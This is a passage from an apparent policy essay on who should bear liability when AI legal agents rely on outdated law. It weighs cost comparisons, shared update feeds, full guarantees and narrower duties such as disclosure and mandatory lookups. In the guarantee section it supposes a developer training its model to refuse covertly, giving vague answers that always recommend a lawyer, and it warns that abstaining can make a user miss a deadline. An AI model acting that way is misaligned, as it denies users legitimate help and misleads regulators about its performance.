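Economists who study liability usually want the cost of an accident to fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the form of liability also affects how much people engage in a risky activity. A company that is liable only for carelessness can ignore the accidents that remain after it has taken proper care. If it must pay for every accident, it also has to consider whether the activity is worth its full cost.

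Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) is about how precise lawmakers should be, but part of it applies here. A precise rule costs more to write, and then spares everyone who uses it the expense of working out what a vague standard means. The more often people need the answer, the more sensible it is to pay for it once in advance. Following amendments works in the same way. If $F$ is what it costs a developer each year to follow some body of law, $n$ the number of deployers that need it, and $c$ what each would spend following it alone, the developer is cheaper when

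$$F < n \times c.$$

Suppose a developer can maintain a feed of all national statutes for $2 million a year, and 50,000 deployers would otherwise spend $200 each, or $10 million in total. Having the developer do the work saves $8 million overall. But suppose one town's letting rules change without much notice and appear only in council papers. Tracking them would cost the developer $50,000 a year, while the 20 deployers that work there could each keep up for $200, or $4,000 in total, so the developer should leave those rules to them. At these prices, the developer's work breaks even at 10,000 deployers for the national feed and 250 for the town's rules.

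The comparison assumes that everyone does the job equally well. A developer might be more accurate than a small letting business, which would justify some extra expense. For the town, the extra $46,000 is $2,300 per deployer. If the penalty for a mistake is $7,500, the developer would have to reduce each deployer's yearly risk of a penalty by about 31 percentage points to justify that. A reduction that large is hard to believe when the deployers are local and can phone the council.

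If a shared feed misses an amendment, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake at once. If 5,000 of the 50,000 deployers each sent one bad notice and paid $7,500, the total would be $37.5 million, almost five years of savings. Deployers checking the law separately would make more mistakes overall, but they would be unlikely to all make the same one in the same week. A developer that runs a shared feed should therefore compare it regularly with a second source.

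Someone other than the developer or deployer may be able to track changes in the law most cheaply. A legal publisher already follows amendments for its own customers and can sell the result to several developers. A government could do it for even less, because it passes the amendments and knows their dates. Public databases that date each version of a law, such as France's, would lower the cost for everyone and give developers less excuse for not using them.

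A company with the duty to keep an agent's legal knowledge current could pay another company to do the work. A deployer could pay a developer, and a developer could pay a publisher. If negotiating contracts took no time or money, it would matter little which company the law initially gave the duty to. But 50,000 small businesses cannot each bargain with a large developer over who will keep up with changes in housing law. They accept its standard terms, which leave the risk with them. This is the best argument for putting at least part of the duty on developers by law.

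### What could go wrong with a full guarantee

Under a full guarantee, the developer would pay whenever its model caused someone a loss by applying outdated law. The most obvious objection is that there is too much law to keep up with. The volume of national legislation alone troubled the judges in *R v Chambers*, and court decisions, local rules and official guidance also change, often with no announcement that software could detect.

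A developer can find out whether a section is still in force, but because people disagree about what laws mean, it cannot promise how a court will read that section. Julio Marrero had the current text of New York's gun law and still lost. This is a good reason to guarantee only that the agent used the text in force on the relevant date, which the developer can check and a court can easily verify. Even this is difficult where old and new rules overlap, as they did for the landlord with the valid April notice.

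A developer might also respond by refusing legal questions, which illustrates Shavell's point about activity. Suppose the developer earns one cent from each legal answer, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a claim for $7,500. The expected cost is 7.5 cents an answer, so the developer would lose money even if each answer were worth several dollars to the person asking. It could charge more, but many people use free chatbots because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they would lose the most. The tax software guarantees show that a company can bear such a risk when customers pay for a specific product, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for free products that answer any question.

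A developer could also make its model refuse without saying so, by training it to give vague answers and recommend a lawyer every time. Such answers are often useless but rarely wrong, so a regulator that counted only wrong answers would see them as an improvement.

Users may also stop checking. A landlord who knows that the developer will pay has less reason to read the notice or open a letter from the council, even though he may be the first to learn that something is wrong. The usual remedy is to make him bear part of the loss. Tax software companies do this by excluding the customer's own mistakes, and the EU's product liability directive lets courts reduce an award when the injured person was at fault. But most users check very little already, so the guarantee might not change their behaviour much. The tenant, who is not a customer, would get nothing from a promise to pay the landlord's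 fine.

Legislatures fine landlords to make them careful, and a developer's promise to pay those fines weakens the deterrent. For this reason, English courts sometimes refuse to let an offender pass on a penalty, although they are more willing to allow it if the offender was not personally at fault. A developer could more safely promise to repay court fees and the cost of a new notice.

### Narrower duties

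Lawmakers could require less of developers than a full guarantee that an agent's legal knowledge is current. Four such requirements would have affected the two landlords differently. One landlord's agent served a type of notice in June that had been repealed, and the other's agent wrongly told him that his valid April notice no longer counted.

| Duty | Repealed notice served in June | Valid April notice wrongly dismissed |
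|---|---|---|
| Disclose the cutoff | Helps if the platform or landlord acts on it | No help, because the agent's knowledge was current |
| Look up the law before consequential acts | Prevents the error if the source is up to date | May not apply, because the agent only gave advice |
| Abstain when the governing version is uncertain | Helps only if something alerts the agent | Helps, if the agent asks when the notice was served |
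| Guarantee named fields | Pays if the field includes eviction notices | Pays only if the guarantee includes transitional rules |

Disclosure is the cheapest option and the easiest to defend, because the developer already knows the model's knowledge cutoff and nobody else can find it out reliably. A useful disclosure would give the date up to which the model's knowledge is reasonably complete, rather than the date of the last file in its training data. It should also reach the person who needs it. The platform can read the developer's documentation, but the landlord will see the date only if the platform puts it next to the draft notice. Disclosure doesn't help someone who ignores it, so it is best treated as a minimum.

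A duty to look up the law would prevent more errors. In the Munich experiments, the dated database helped greatly, but the software searched it every time. The duty should therefore not depend on whether the model detects a need to check. The platform could list the acts that have legal consequences, such as serving a notice, filing a claim or withholding a deposit, and block each one until the software has fetched the current provision and recorded its date. This duty fits the platform better than the developer, because the platform decides which actions its agent can take. The developer would have to supply a model that uses the fetched text instead of what it learned in training.

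The list would need to include some kinds of advice, because telling somebody that a right has ended, or that no deadline applies, can be as harmful as sending the wrong form. The landlord with the April notice lost his right because he believed the agent's answer and did nothing, and the agent took no action that could have triggered a check.

The Munich experiments showed that models are bad at knowing when to abstain. Ordinary software could sometimes make that decision for them, by stopping the agent whenever the database has not been updated for a month, or whenever the user has given no date and two versions of the rule might apply. But abstaining can also do harm. If the landlord asks about his April notice on 30 July, an agent that refuses to answer until a lawyer is available may make him miss the next day's deadline. It would do better to tell him that it is unsure which rules apply,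 that a deadline may be about to pass, and that he needs a lawyer at once.

The most promising way to get a real guarantee is to limit it to named fields. For private evictions in England, a company might guarantee, up to a fixed sum, that its agent uses the correct form and the current grounds. It could exclude errors caused by facts that the landlord got wrong, such as whether he protected the deposit. The company would name only fields that it could test and keep up with, which are roughly those where the cost comparison favours central tracking. Customers would also learn in which fields they have to check the law themselves. After the action against DoNotPay, an American company would be wise to have its test results ready before advertising such a guarantee.

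A government could go further and make the guarantee compulsory for any agent sold for a particular legal task. A developer could still leave eviction notices out of its product, but it could not sell an eviction agent and disclaim responsibility for knowing whether the notice still exists. General chatbots would be subject only to the duties of disclosure and checking, so people without a lawyer could still ask them questions. As with the standard of care, the boundary would have to depend on what an agent does for its users, whatever the platform calls it.
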